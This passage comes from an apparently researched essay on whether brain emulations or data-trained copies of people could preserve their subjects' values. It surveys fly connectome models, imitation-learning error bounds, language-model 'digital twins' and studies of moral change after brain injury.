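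Some of the errors have known causes. Simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. In a living fly, the same neuron might already be active, and inhibiting it would quiet it. The simulation also leaves out neuropeptides, direct electrical connections between cells, the shapes of neurons, and internal states such as hunger. Usnea, a neuron the simulation got wrong, seems to depend on peptides. When the researchers disabled a peptide-processing gene in Usnea neurons alone, feeding was impaired as if they had silenced the neurons.

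### Wiring plus a job to do

A different fly model uses training to fill in the missing properties of neurons. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types that help a fly see motion. They took the connections from a connectome but did not know each neuron's response speed or resting voltage, or the strength of each synapse. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left 734 numbers to find instead of well over a million.

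They found these numbers by training the network to detect motion in short video clips, using no recordings from flies. They then compared the simulated neurons with the results of 26 earlier studies of living ones. Some neurons in the fly's eye respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker, and experimenters had established the preference of 32 types. The median prediction of the ten best networks was right for all 32. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion.

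Both the wiring and the training mattered. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknowns, the simulation still predicted which cells respond more strongly to brightening or to darkening, but not which detect motion. It predicted activity poorly when it was trained with only a rough diagram of which types of cell connect.

The results also bear on Seung's idea that a modeller could predict a neuron's behaviour from its type. Merging the four subtypes of T4, and likewise of T5, did not make the predictions worse, but merging all excitatory cells into one type and all inhibitory cells into another made them about as bad as predictions from random values. Dozens of types therefore seem to be enough for this part of a fly, although the test cannot show whether learning makes two cells of the same type differ. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*,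 Seung (2024) goes further and uses the fly's wiring to predict that several types of visual cell detect the orientation of shapes, which he leaves for others to test.

Lappalainen and colleagues' method falls between the scanning view and Byrnes's. The modeller has to know what task a circuit performs but not how it works, because training finds a way to do the task. The task is easy to specify for motion vision, but nobody can yet say what the circuits behind fairness or compassion should compute.

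Neither fly simulation has a body. Lappalainen and colleagues note that detailed simulated fly bodies now exist and could be joined to models of the brain. But lifelike walking would be weak evidence that the brain model is accurate if the simulated body had its own leg controller. Silencing the same neurons in the simulated fly and a real one would be a better test.

### Same wiring, different brains

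Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same wiring on the same task, but the networks did not all work the same way. The cell type T4c responded to upward motion in some networks, as it does in real flies, while in others it responded to downward motion or had no preferred direction. The networks with upward-tuned cells did best, with an average error of 5.297, but the error for those with downward-tuned cells was just 0.4 percent higher, at 5.316. Someone who judged the networks only by how well they detected motion could easily have chosen one whose T4c cells responded to the wrong direction.

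In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder used a three-cell model of part of the lobster stomach circuit that Byrnes cites. They simulated more than 20 million versions of it, varying the synapse strengths and the properties of each cell. Versions with very different settings produced almost the same rhythm, so a correct rhythm does not show that the settings behind it are correct.

A small example shows why this matters for a copy. Suppose an input drives a middle neuron through ten synapses, and the middle neuron drives an output neuron through ten more. The scan gives both counts, but not the strength of each synapse, which is *a* in the first group and *b* in the second. For an input of 1,

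middle = 10a

output = 10b × 10a = 100ab

If the output is 6, then ab must be 0.06. Here are two of the many possible solutions:

| | a | b | Middle neuron | Output | Output if something else adds 1 to the middle neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Brain B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The two brains have identical wiring and behave identically until something new affects the middle neuron. The two models of the man who returns lost wallets differ in the same way. One recording of the middle neuron is enough to tell the brains apart. If it reads 2, then a is 0.2 and b must be 0.3, so the modeller can predict the response to the new input without having seen it.

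Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar have studied this problem in much larger networks. They train a "student" network to match a "teacher" that has the same wiring but whose neurons have different, unknown properties. A student trained to match the teacher's performance on a task often has different internal activity. Training it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons can be enough to make the rest match too, because connected neurons affect one another and a recording of one carries information about its neighbours. The number of recorded neurons needed depends mainly on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, rather than on how many neurons it has.

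Their theory supports combining a scan with recordings, as Aurelia Song suggested. It is less helpful for a plan that starts with a brain already preserved, because no one can go back and record its activity. Lappalainen and colleagues' fly networks show what a recording can add. In the networks where T4c prefers the correct direction, two other cell types that feed into it also have the correct preferences, so measuring T4c is enough to determine the preferences of all three.

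Sparse wiring reduces the need for recordings. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its task and a map of its connections, without their strengths. When 10 percent of the possible connections existed, the reconstructed activity had a median correlation of 0.85 with the original. At 80 percent, the median was 0.38, because many more strengths were unknown and the task could be done in more ways. When rough estimates of connection strength were added, the correlation was above 0.9 at every connection density tested.

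### From flies to people

Brains are sparsely wired, and a human neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the billions of others. In that respect, the result with artificial networks is encouraging for human uploading. But those networks were small, and the researchers knew exactly what task each one performed. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that early connectome-based models show promise, and that the challenge will be extending them to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do.

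Small animals are also easier to model because researchers can find the same neuron, or the same small group of similar neurons, in one fly after another. They can map it in one animal, measure it in a second and switch it on in a third. Human brains do not match cell for cell, so a modeller would have to rely on broader cell types and would have more trouble checking the result.

The fly experiments also tested abilities flies are born with, such as tasting sugar, cleaning their antennae and seeing motion. None tested whether a simulation had kept something one particular fly had learned. This may matter less for a copy that only has to keep widely shared human values. But the fly models are weakest at representing motivation, on which values surely depend. Hunger changes how a fly's sugar-sensing neurons respond, so a fly can refuse food it would have accepted a few hours earlier, even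 though its wiring is essentially the same. Shiu and colleagues expect their method to do badly wherever neuromodulators or peptides have a large role. Peptides such as oxytocin have a large role in the human hypothalamus. A wiring-based copy of a person might therefore reproduce vision long before it reproduced hunger, fear or affection.

### Memories in preserved tissue

No one has yet read a memory out of a preserved brain, so the evidence on whether its structure holds enough information to do so is indirect. *Structural brain preservation* points out that surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients keep their long-term memories and personality without major loss. Worms also kept a learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them, but *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by a researcher who ran that experiment, says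 that nobody has independently replicated it. Long-term memories therefore don't seem to need continuous activity. But these patients and worms kept all their molecules as well as their wiring, so their recovery doesn't show which of those a scanner would have to record.

For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They received 312 responses, 33 from researchers who study the physical traces of memory and 279 from people who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. They asked respondents to imagine a brain preserved under ideal conditions, with chemicals that fix its structure followed by storage at low temperature.

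| What a modeller would have | What might be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| A well-preserved brain | Decoding at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| A detailed map of one brain, and recordings from other members of the species | An emulation that reproduces the original's long-term memory behaviour | 40% |
| A detailed map of one brain, and recordings of that same brain's cells | An emulation that reproduces the original's long-term memory behaviour | 62% |

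The rise from 40 to 62 percent fits Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result that recordings can determine what the wiring alone does not. But the question assumed detailed recordings of the individual's brain cells, far more than any present instrument could collect from a person.

Answers on decoding memories were also split, clustering around 10 percent and 75 percent, with fewer people near the median. Respondents tended to guess that their colleagues' estimates would be close to their own, so many may not know that the field is divided. Memory specialists had a lower median than the other respondents, 30 percent against 50, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

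About 70 percent of respondents agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than in molecular details. But most also thought that reading out at least some memories would require knowing the types and positions of individual molecules. These answers are compatible if, as Dalrymple argues, a synapse's strength depends on molecules that its shape does not reveal. If so, the typical respondent would expect a scan that records only shapes to miss some memories.

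Only 12 percent of the memory specialists and 7 percent of the conference group replied to the invitation, so the sample may not represent neuroscientists in general. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that uploading enthusiasts were overrepresented. The questions were about memories, not character or values, which a copy might keep even if it lost many memories.

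The median survey respondent expected an emulation to have a 50 percent chance of existing by 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The survey defined an emulation strictly, so a lo-fi copy could come sooner, but the date for the worm is still about sixty years after biologists first mapped its wiring.

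## Do models trained on data still match their subject in new situations?

Training a copy on recordings of a living person doesn't require reading a preserved brain. But the copy can only be as good as the evidence that person leaves behind, and people leave less than one might expect.

### What ten years of behaviour can reveal

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements from most of the past century and concludes that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, hits about 10 keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit. A memory champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. The other tasks reviewed range from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

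Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day is awake for about 210 million seconds in ten years, so their behaviour over that time carries

210 million seconds × 10 bits per second ≈ 2 billion bits,

or about 260 megabytes.

The brain's synapses could hold far more. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how precisely a brain sets the strength of a synapse, using its size as a guide. In tiny blocks of rat hippocampus, they looked for places where one axon had formed two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. The two synapses in such a pair have had the same history of signals, so learning should have made them equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is. The sizes within a pair typically varied by only about 8 percent, while synapses in general differed by a factor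 of 60. That leaves room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse. The sample was small, with 17 pairs from three animals, but if human synapses are similar, 100 trillion of them could hold

100 trillion synapses × 4.7 bits ≈ 470 trillion bits.

This is more than 200,000 times as much as ten years of behaviour. Published counts of human neurons and synapses vary widely (Nowinski, 2024, *On human nanoscale synaptome*), but even with a tenth as many synapses, the ratio would be above 20,000.

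Each bit of evidence can, on average, at most halve the number of possibilities, so two billion bits can't pick out one arrangement of synapses from all those that 470 trillion bits can describe. Many differently wired brains would have produced the same ten years of behaviour, and no training method can identify the real one from the behaviour alone.

Recovering someone's values is a smaller task. Zheng and Meister point out that a brain never needs most of its storage capacity. The human genome contains at most 6 billion bits, and a person who learned at 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would add about 30 billion. The total is less than 5 gigabytes, about a ten-thousandth of what the synapses could hold. Most differences in how synapses are arranged therefore probably don't reflect anything the person inherited or learned. By this count, ten years of behaviour provides about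 a seventeenth of the total. Much of the missing information is common to everyone, so a modeller could learn it from other people.

One objection is that people absorb a great deal without noticing it. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, so even a brain that adapted perfectly would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good answer for vision, but it is harder to say how many bits a frightening childhood adds to a person's character.

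Identifying a person's values might take little evidence. Suppose a modeller has a list of a million possible characters, one of which is the subject's. Twenty bits are enough to identify it, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If each recorded decision supplied only a hundredth of a bit about the subject's character, 2,000 decisions would be enough.

The evidence has to be relevant to the question. Ten years of film of a man who returns lost wallets may contain billions of bits and still not show what he would do when no one is watching.

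The figure of 10 bits per second also leaves out some useful evidence. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it counts only what changes the outcome of a task. Hitting a key harder doesn't change the text, so the extra force isn't counted. Such details might matter to a modeler, since a pause before a generous offer could show that the person was reluctant to make it.

Brain recordings could add much more information. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, the same rate as the whole person's behaviour. Recording 1,000 neurons for eight hours a day would yield about 100 billion bits in a year, 50 times as much as ten years of behaviour. The useful amount would be smaller, because neurons partly repeat one another and much of what they transmit is unrelated to choices.

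### How small mistakes grow

A copy that has learned its subject's habits almost perfectly can still go wrong when it runs on its own. Machine learning normally assumes that a model will face the same kinds of situations in use as in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed why behavioural cloning breaks this assumption. The model's own actions help determine what it faces next, so one mistake can lead it into a situation its subject never faced, where it is more likely to make another.

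*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their result as a formula. Suppose the subject always does the same thing in the same situation, and the copy errs with probability ε in situations the subject would meet. Over a run of H decisions,

expected errors ≤ min(H, εH²)

If the copy makes one error in 10,000 decisions on familiar ground, one might expect 0.1 errors in a run of 1,000. The formula allows up to 100:

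εH² = 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100

This is a worst case, but a simple example comes close to it. Suppose the copy gets every decision wrong after its first mistake. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is 9.5 percent, and on average about 500 decisions remain after the first one, so the expected number of errors is about 48. Nine runs out of ten would be flawless, so a short series of tests could easily miss the problem. For a run of 10,000 decisions, the formula allows up to 10,000 errors, so it provides no guarantee.

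Mistakes about values could compound in the same way. Recordings of a scrupulously honest woman contain no examples of her covering up a lie. If her copy lies by mistake, it must decide whether to confess and how to answer the next question, in a situation she never faced.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that how fast errors grow depends heavily on the loss used in training. With a logarithmic loss, as used in the two-term formula for training a copy on behaviour and brain activity, the worst-case error for a consistent subject grows only in proportion to the length of the run. Doubling the run then doubles the errors instead of quadrupling them. This requires the copy to use the same rule at every step, instead of learning a separate one for each. They also trained networks to imitate programs that controlled a simulated walking body and played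 an Atari game, and found that longer runs did not make the imitators relatively worse.

Unlike these programs, people don't always make the same choice in the same situation. Foster and colleagues show that for such subjects the errors can still grow with the square of the run's length, unless the situation allows recovery from mistakes. They also assume that the network can exactly represent how the subject chooses, though they say this assumption is straightforward to relax.

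Movement is also difficult to imitate, because a limb can be slightly out of place in endless ways. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors in such tasks can grow exponentially, even when the system being controlled is stable. An error that grew by 1 percent at each step would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. Training data that covers a good range of situations can prevent this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends collecting more varied demonstrations and having the model commit to several actions at a time.

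For a project like Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads, this suggests that another month of filming a mouse's routine may be less useful than a few days of disturbing it. Researchers could block the mouse's usual path or move its food and record how it recovers. With human subjects, they would need to do something similar, such as making people break a promise in a game and then giving them a chance to put it right.

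A living subject can also correct the copy. In a method called DAgger, which Ross and others introduced in 2011, the model acts while the expert says what they would have done in each situation, and the model then trains on those answers. How well this works depends on how much damage one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the damage never exceeds the equivalent of five errors, and the copy errs once in 10,000 decisions even in the situations it creates for itself, the limit for 1,000 decisions falls from 100 errors to 0.5:

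5 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5

If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, the method may be no better than ordinary cloning.

This is an advantage of recording a living person over scanning a dead one. But the subject can only say what they think they would do in the copy's position, and people often predict their own behaviour badly.

### Mice watching new patterns

Animal experiments can test whether a model stays accurate when the situation changes. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, the mouse study that pooled recordings from eight animals, includes one of the best tests so far. After training the shared part of the network, the researchers froze it and fitted only the remaining parts to four new mice. Those parts handled such things as each mouse's eye position, running and individual neurons' responses. The training data were all natural films,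 but the researchers also tested the model on still photographs and four kinds of artificial pattern, including drifting stripes, flashing dots and moving dots.

The researchers scored each model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the neurons' noise. A perfect model would score 1. On new natural films, the shared model's median score passed 0.65 in every mouse with less than 30 minutes of that mouse's data. Models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour. On the drifting stripes, the shared model scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of film, while the single-mouse models needed over an hour.

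*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that the shared model also did better than the single-mouse models on every other kind of new stimulus. This supports Gwern's plan to learn from many brains before adapting to one. The match still isn't close. A score of 0.65 means the model explains roughly 42 percent of the variation a perfect model could explain, and 0.55 means roughly 30 percent.

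A model trained on recordings of a brain is already useful after that brain is gone. Researchers recorded one mouse's responses to films and then sliced its visual cortex for electron microscopy, so nobody could show that animal anything new. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) uses a model of this kind to predict how the lost neurons would have responded to other images.

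Drifting stripes are new to the model, but natural films contain many moving edges, and the same visual circuits process both. A copy of a person faces larger changes. A comparable test for the mouse might replace the film with a rival or a predator, changing what the mouse was trying to do as well as what it saw.

*OmniMouse*, from 2026, shows how far more data can take this approach. Its training data came from 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortices of 73 mice, about 150 billion tokens in all. The largest versions of the model predicted one second of activity with these correlations:

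| What the model receives | Correlation with recorded activity |
|---|---|
| The previous second of activity | 0.25 |
| The previous second of activity and the film | 0.34 |
| The activity of 256 other neurons | 0.30 |
| The activity of 256 other neurons and the film | 0.37 |

These scores aren't corrected for noise, so they look worse than the earlier study's and can't be compared with them. Even so, predicting one second of brain activity from the second before it is clearly hard. Making the model larger than 80 million parameters, which is tiny for a modern AI system, helped little. Adding data kept helping, but only modestly. When a small version of the model was trained on 323 recording sessions instead of eight, the correlation between its forecasts from past activity and the actual activity rose from 0.18 to 0.22.

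The model was tested on mice that had also contributed training data, so the scores don't measure how well it would transfer to a new animal. The researchers suspect that their films and images may not have been varied enough.

Larval zebrafish have the largest vertebrate brain in which anyone can record every neuron. They are transparent, so a light-sheet microscope can film activity throughout the brain for hours. *ZAPBench* (2025) uses such a recording of one fish, made while it was shown various visual stimuli, to test how well models predict later brain activity from earlier activity, up to about 30 seconds ahead. It leaves one type of stimulus out of the training data to test predictions on it.

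The researchers also plan to map the connections in the same fish's brain. Modellers could then predict the fish's response to the missing stimulus from the recordings alone, from the wiring alone and from both, to see how much each contributes.

### Language models that imitate particular people

Most of the evidence on humans comes from language models that researchers have asked to answer as particular people. These models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so a short record of someone might be enough to adapt a model to that person, as Gwern hopes to do with brains.

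For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched about 69 percent of people's answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81 percent of their own earlier answers. The study's main result is the first figure divided by the second, 85 percent.

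Much of that score didn't require the interview. Given only a person's age, sex, race and political outlook, the model scored 71 percent on the same scale. The interview closed about half of the remaining gap.

The model matched groups better than individuals. The researchers repeated five social science experiments with people and with their simulated counterparts, and the effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98. For individuals playing economic games, deciding how much money to share or whether to cooperate, the correlation was only 0.66, even after allowing for people's own inconsistency. With only five experiments, the 0.98 is not very reliable. The games come closer than the survey to testing what a copy would do when it had something to lose, so the 0.66 is more worrying for uploading.

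Olivier Toubia of Columbia University and his colleagues created "digital twins" of about 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues, compared people with their twins in 19 new studies, many on subjects the original questions had not covered. The twins' answers were about 75 percent accurate, but twins created from demographic information alone were just as accurate. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2.

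These results are compatible because people often give similar answers. Suppose nearly everyone rates honesty at 8, 9 or 10 out of 10. A model that always answers 9 will rarely be off by more than one point, so it will look accurate, but its answers won't show which people care most about honesty. Correlation measures how well a model captures those differences, and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 percent of them. Twins that used the detailed record had higher correlations than the demographic ones.

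The twins were also more accurate for people with moderate political views, and less accurate on political questions than on social ones. One would expect this if a model falls back on common opinions when it lacks information. A lo-fi upload of an unusual person might therefore be more conventional than the original, and people who knew the person only slightly might not notice.

Matching the average is much more encouraging if a copy only has to hold widely shared values. If most people would refuse to harm a stranger for money, the typical answer is the right one. But these tests mainly measure how a model answers questions. A copy also has to make a long series of decisions that fit together as one person's character, and typical answers averaged from many people may not fit together that way.

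### Centaur and the problem of running alone

Marcel Binz and colleagues' *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama model trained on decisions instead of interviews. The training data covered more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of training better than specialised psychological models did.

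Its predictions also remained good after some changes to the tasks. The researchers replaced the spaceships in one experiment's story with magic carpets, added a third option to a task that had offered two, and tested the model on logical reasoning, which was not among its training tasks. These changes are larger than showing a mouse a new film, but they are all still within psychology experiments.

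Centaur is a model of people in general. Its input includes the choices a person has already made in the same experiment, so its predictions can reflect that person's caution or impulsiveness. But it doesn't keep a lasting model of that person across different kinds of task, so its success at predicting a stranger's next choice doesn't show that it could copy a particular person.

The usual test is also easier than running a copy. Centaur receives the person's real earlier choices before each prediction, so its errors don't affect later predictions. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate a whole series of choices as a participant would. Its behaviour differed systematically from people's, even though it had predicted their next choices well. Compounding errors are one possible reason, but a model can also predict single choices well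 without having learned the strategy that produced them.

Other critics question what Centaur has learned. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with a request to choose option A. A person would have chosen A, but Centaur often kept giving the answers that had been right for the original task. It seems to have relied partly on patterns in the material that happened to predict people's choices under the original instructions but no longer did once the instructions changed.

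A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* had been more hopeful about such shortcuts. He cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many things is to be them. On this view, a copy that passed enough different tests would probably have to work like its subject. Centaur shows that 160 experiments are not enough, at least for a network that began as a language model. The participant also expected that researchers would have to check whether a copy's responses had the same causes as the original's, and thought that experience in detecting when language models only appear to understand would help.

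### Does brain data improve the predictions?

Brain recordings might expose such shortcuts. Some evidence suggests that they contain information about choices that people's reports don't. In *Neural Predictors of Purchases* (2007), Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned people while they looked at products and prices and decided whether to buy. Activity in three brain regions just before each decision helped to predict it, even after the researchers accounted for people's stated preferences.

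That experiment predicted each decision using brain activity from the same decision. An upload won't have this data, since it is no longer connected to its subject's brain. Recordings can improve an upload only through what it learns from them in training and can use later, which is a harder test.

Scans have been much less informative about lasting differences between people. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Scott Marek and colleagues (2022) used MRI data from about 50,000 people to compare brain features with measures such as intelligence and mental health. The typical correlation between a single brain feature and a single trait was about 0.01, and the largest they could replicate was 0.16. Models that combine many features do better, but brief scans of people lying still are a poor substitute for observing their behaviour.

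Yet the same sort of scan can identify the person scanned. Emily Finn and colleagues (2015) matched two scans of the same person among 126 people more than 90 percent of the time by comparing which brain regions were active together. So the scans contain stable information about individuals, though most of it may have little to do with character.

The mouse models don't settle whether brain data helps either. OmniMouse can infer where a mouse is looking, how wide its pupils are and how fast it is running, with an average correlation of up to 0.77. But it uses brain activity recorded at the same time, so it isn't predicting what the mouse will do next. These behaviours are also spontaneous, and its developers say it is unclear whether the approach would work for more complex ones.

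A fairer experiment would train two copies of the same mouse on the same behaviour and give only one the brain recordings. Researchers would then disconnect the recording equipment, put the mouse somewhere unfamiliar, and see which copy better predicted the mouse's behaviour over the next hour. Mitelut's work with freely moving rodents would suit this test better than experiments that show films to a mouse whose head is held still.

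## How much error can a copy contain before its values change?

A copy of a person will contain errors, whether it is made from recordings, a scan or both. No experiment has measured how accurate a copy must be to keep the person's values, because nobody has such a copy to test. The evidence is indirect and comes from people with brain injuries, people taking drugs that act on the brain, and artificial networks that researchers have damaged on purpose.

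It matters a great deal whether abilities or values fail first as a copy gets worse. Garbled speech would be obvious at once, but if the copy stayed articulate and clever, a change in what it cared about might go unnoticed for years.

### Choices, reasons and reflection

The weakest test of a copy's values is whether it makes the same choices as its subject in the situations researchers try. A stronger test is whether it makes those choices for the same reasons. Researchers could check this by changing one feature of a situation at a time and seeing whether the copy's and the subject's choices change in the same way. The hardest test is whether the copy would reach the same conclusions as its subject after years of learning, arguing and reconsidering.

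Suppose a woman avoids meat because she minds the suffering of animals, while her copy avoids it out of disgust. They always order the same meals, so the copy passes the first test. But when they are offered meat grown from cells, for which no animal suffered, she tries it and the copy refuses, so the copy fails the second test.

A better copy might also mind animals' suffering, but slightly less than she does when the animal is unfamiliar. It would refuse beef and accept the cultured meat, as she does. But if both then spent a year reading about whether prawns feel pain, she might give up prawns while the copy kept eating them. The original error was too small to affect any choice the researchers had tested, but it led the copy to a different conclusion after reflection.

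Nobody could run the third test exactly. A frozen copy would forget what it had read, and the woman herself might reach a different conclusion if she read the same books in another order. At most, we could require the copy's conclusions to fall within the range she might have reached.

A similar gap between choices and reasons appears in real patients. Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, interviewed seven people with a disease that attacks the frontal and temporal lobes and changes social behaviour early. They gave these patients and seven healthy older people seven moral dilemmas, including whether to push someone in front of a runaway trolley to save five others and whether to keep some money or donate it. On a scale from 7 to 28, where a lower score means more willingness to put the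 general good first, the patients averaged 15.1 and the healthy group 15.7.

The two groups felt very differently about these choices. The patients made 10 of the 12 mentions of joy, and the healthy group made five of the six mentions of guilt. The patients explained their choices mostly in terms of kindness and altruism, but reasoned less precisely. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the disease had changed very little. But the groups were tiny, and the study couldn't compare the patients with their former selves, as a test of a copy would have to compare it with the original.

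### Character after large losses

H.M., the amnesic patient whom Dalrymple compared to an upload that cannot learn, kept a recognisable character. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a 2018 review, quotes the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who described him as altruistic and courteous, with high moral standards for his own conduct. When she asked him about the surgeon who had operated on him, H.M. said he was glad that what the surgeon learned had helped other people too. These are anecdotes, since nobody examined his moral choices thoroughly, but Corkin knew him well.

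*Memory as Social Glue* describes another amnesic man, K.C., who lost nearly all of his hippocampus in a motorcycle accident in 1981 and could no longer re-experience any event from his life. He remained polite, friendly and cooperative. But he had been an extroverted thrill-seeker, and after the accident he was reserved and rarely started a conversation. The accident also injured other brain regions, including the amygdala, which is important for emotion, so memory loss may not explain the change.

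Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cerebrum to stop constant seizures. Eileen Vining and colleagues at Johns Hopkins reviewed 58 of these children in 1997 and marvelled at how much of a child's memory, personality and sense of humour remained, whichever half they had taken out. In 2019, Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had the surgery as children. Each remaining half contained the usual brain networks, with unusually strong connections between them.

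These results don't show that half the information in a brain is enough. Disease had usually damaged the lost half already, and a child's brain has years to reorganise. The remaining half is also intact, synapses included, whereas a lo-fi copy has small errors in every region.

Alzheimer's disease is a closer comparison, because it damages the brain gradually and widely. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies, 12 of which included people with frontotemporal dementia and seven of which included people with Alzheimer's. People with Alzheimer's typically kept their emotional aversion to harming others even as their reasoning declined, while people with frontotemporal dementia often lost some of that aversion. The reviewers conclude that moral changes depend on which networks degenerate rather than on overall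 mental decline.

Families seem to notice the same difference. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015) asked 248 relatives of patients whether the patient still seemed like the same person. Frontotemporal dementia reduced perceived identity the most, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly attacks the nerves that control movement, reduced it the least. Changes in moral character explained most of the loss, and amnesia had no measurable effect. In their earlier online survey, summarised in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, people also treated moral traits as the most important part of who someone is. *The moral self and moral duties* suggests this may be why people regard someone with dementia as the same person even after substantial memory loss.

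Relatives can tell only whether a patient seems the same, but they know the patient far better than a tester with a questionnaire would, and they see the patient make choices that have consequences.

### Small injuries that change moral choices

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six people in whom a burst blood vessel or the removal of a tumour had damaged it on both sides in adulthood. They compared them with 12 people with injuries elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people.

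Everyone answered questions about 50 scenarios. Eight of these described a shocking act for selfish gain or convenience, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and the patients rejected all eight, as almost everyone else did. But in each of 13 harder scenarios, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, a larger share of the patients approved. Their odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of people with other brain injuries.

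The six patients had broadly normal intelligence, and earlier research had shown that people with this injury still know the rules of moral conduct. Their losses were mainly emotional. A psychologist who didn't know the study's purpose rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, using interviews and reports from their families.

Later studies support the finding. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine other studies that found a similar shift in people with ventromedial damage, other frontal injuries or frontotemporal dementia. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people who sweat more while considering such a harm are less likely to endorse it, and patients with ventromedial damage endorse it without this sweat response.

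Damage to the hippocampus can have the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave the same scenarios to five British men with amnesia and 11 healthy men. The two groups answered alike on the easier scenarios, such as whether to keep the cash from a rich man's lost wallet. On the 13 hard ones, the amnesic men approved of the harmful act 34 percent of the time and the healthy men 65 percent. The healthy men said they had pictured the scene and weighed the lives the act would save, while the amnesic men mostly hadn't pictured it and went by a gut feeling that hurting anyone was wrong.

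This counts against the idea that amnesia leaves values untouched. The injury was also small. The men's two hippocampi combined were about 0.9 cubic centimetres smaller than the healthy group's, a difference of less than a thousandth of the brain's volume. But five people is a very small sample, and studies of other amnesic patients have given conflicting results. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome* compared 20 healthy people with 20 people who had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often caused by heavy drinking and poor nutrition. The patients' moral reasoning was much less developed on one set of dilemmas, but the difference on another set could have been due to chance.

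The two sets of answers to the 13 hard scenarios look odd when compared. McCormick and colleagues report that the patients with ventromedial damage in the earlier study approved 70.5 percent of the time. Dividing those patients' odds of approving by 4.7 suggests that the healthy people in that study approved roughly 34 percent of the time.

| | Healthy people who approved | Patients who approved |
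|---|---|---|
| Iowa, ventromedial damage | about 34% | 70.5% |
| Britain, hippocampal damage | 65.0% | 33.8% |

Each group of patients answered much as the healthy people in the other study did. The healthy groups may have differed because they were small and came from different countries, and one was all male. But if ordinary groups can differ this much, a copy's choices could shift as far as those of a patient with brain damage and still look human, so counting them would not reveal the problem.

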